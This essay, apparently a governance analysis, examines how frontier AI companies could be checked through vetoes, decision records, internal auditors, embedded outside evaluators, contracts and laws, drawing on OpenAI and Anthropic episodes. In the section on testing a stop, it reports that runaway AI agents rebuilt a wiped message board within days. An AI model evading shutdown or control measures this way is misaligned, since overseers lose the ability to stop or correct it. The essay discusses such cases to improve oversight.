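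Shared incentives make a delay more likely when everyone must agree to it. If the first company's four people always made the same decision, the delay would happen 80 percent of the time. But a company that relies on separate vetoes should give them to people with different employers, sources of pay and sources of information.

Vetoes also stop harmless releases. If three people each have a veto, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a harmless release, they will block 27 percent of harmless releases. Some of those will be urgent safety fixes, such as a patch for a security hole or a better-behaved replacement for a model that customers already use. A company could apply the veto only to releases that add capabilities, and let one named person approve patches and returns to an older version. Product leaders would then have a reason to describe launches as fixes,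 so someone else should decide which releases count as fixes. OpenAI had this kind of dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through its deployment safety board.

### A name and a tested stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record for every consequential decision, started before anyone acts on the decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary of the record, and an independent supervisor would see all of it. Only the supervisor would see objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The record would name any executive who overrode a warning.

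Such a record might have settled Murati's allegation that Altman falsely told her the legal department had exempted a model from review. An exemption would have required a lawyer's name and written reasons before the launch. If Altman was mistaken or misunderstood, the lawyer could have corrected the error within a day. In 2023, the directors would also have had dated evidence in addition to the screenshots, which would expose Murati. A record at OpenAI would have helped less with the GPT-4 test in India, because Microsoft ran it.

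The stop needs testing because it may not work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service that its runaway agents had been using in 2026 and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting. A rehearsal with an outside observer might have shown that closing one channel was not enough. A launch delay would be easier to rehearse. Staff could check who has to cancel the advertising, what customer contracts allow, and whether anyone still follows the order when the chief executive is traveling.

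OpenAI's framework already makes the chief executive or his designee responsible for every release, but it doesn't specify what happens to him if he accepts a risk unwisely. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that if the person named in a record faces no consequences, "the name is decoration." They want a serious failure to trigger a public review of whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. They also recognize that people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

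They also suggest replacing the arbitrary three-month delay with one that lasts until the company finishes a list of checks it has committed to. For each new generation of models, the company would also publish how long it took to build the model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic its engineers had noticed in May, so a 90-day delay might have been barely long enough to find the problem, let alone fix it. But a company might never finish an open-ended list, and staff and investors would find it harder to wait without a date. A compromise would be a 90-day minimum, after which the safety committee has to confirm in writing that the listed work is complete.

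### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has adapted the "three lines of defense" model, common in banking and other industries, for AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks day to day. The second is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. Auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior managers and report directly to the board.

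In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk, inform directors more accurately, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. OpenAI's board had no such auditor in 2023, and its directors couldn't check Sutskever's memo without alerting Altman's executives. An auditor with routine access to the records could have asked how many of the three GPT-4 additions the joint safety committee had approved, without anyone guessing that Altman's job was at stake. The board could then have explained its reasons if it still decided to dismiss him.

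Auditors wouldn't have changed the balance of power that weekend, since Microsoft's job offers and the staff's threat to leave didn't depend on whether the accusations were true. Schuett also concedes that internal audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognize bad practices. A company could make capture harder by requiring the board's consent to cut the auditors' budget or dismiss their head. Bad practices are difficult to recognize in a field with few settled methods, but checking whether a required test took place is easier.

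For models that a company uses only internally, Stix and colleagues propose a supervising board and a team that enforces the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review. The team would belong to the second line in Schuett's scheme, so the auditors would check its work too.

### Evaluators inside the building

On September 9, 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Three days later, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first of three steps toward slowing AI development. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety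 standards that limit the pace. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with issues such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and promised that evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. That same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators' job would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments."

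An evaluator with that job could have helped Superalignment. She could have asked in the first month what "20 percent" meant, compared the answer with the quarterly budgets, and published the result while Sutskever and Leike still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders might then have supplied the chips or admitted that they wouldn't. Instead, outsiders learned of the shortage only after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

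METR had already begun working inside Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there over eleven weeks and conducted around fifteen staff interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators.

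The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This gave outsiders a rare view of a disagreement about a threshold among people with access, but not most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

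OpenAI's program began on November 16 and is narrower. Apollo Research, one of its four evaluators, has a team of six there for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo's work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

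Limits on whom evaluators can talk to matter most at a divided company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee who thinks her managers are hiding a problem would have to reveal herself to OpenAI before she could discuss it with Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

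Even full access may not be enough if the evaluators aren't independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Critics have attacked some evaluators for the opposite reason, their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI risk (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

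Funding is another weakness. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma, raises a more basic concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran its tests without knowing whether those tests would detect the danger. If Cotra is right, evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, which makes Anthropic's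 redactions a bigger problem than they look.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that his proposal lacks three things bank supervisors have: pay that the banks they watch can't cut off, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act, for example by blocking a dividend. Even supervisors with such powers may not use all of them. Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

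### Contracts and laws

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using contracts to turn the evaluator into a supervisor. All participating companies would pay into a common fund. A named person outside the chief executive's control could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. This power would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, to protect the first to sign.

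A contract of this kind would have mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model without guaranteed safeguards. The pledge was in Anthropic's own policy, so the company could rewrite it. Had Anthropic made the pledge to an outside body, it would have needed that body's consent or faced a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough to matter, like the $20 billion that SoftBank could withhold from OpenAI. Even then, a company might withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country if stopping meant losing years of work.

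A law would be harder to escape. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modeled on those for aviation, with mandatory technical testing of frontier models. Without such a law, even a member of Congress may not get the information he requests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested after its models' security incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions.

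The federal government has already slowed a model release without a law requiring it. The Information reported that OpenAI limited GPT 5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. None of OpenAI's internal reviewers had that much control over who could use a model.

A government with this power could also misuse it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. An official who can hold back a model for safety reasons could also hold it back to punish a critic or help a favored competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied while the rules are secret, and Semafor reported that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework.

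Rosenbacke and colleagues propose several limits on whoever has the power to order a stop. The rules would specify in advance what evidence a stop requires. An emergency stop would be short, only an independent body could extend it, and the company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would have to record decisions both to act and not to act, and would have to wait before taking a job at the company. A short stop limits the damage a captured official can do. But if the independent body is too divided to agree on an extension, the stop expires and the launch goes ahead.
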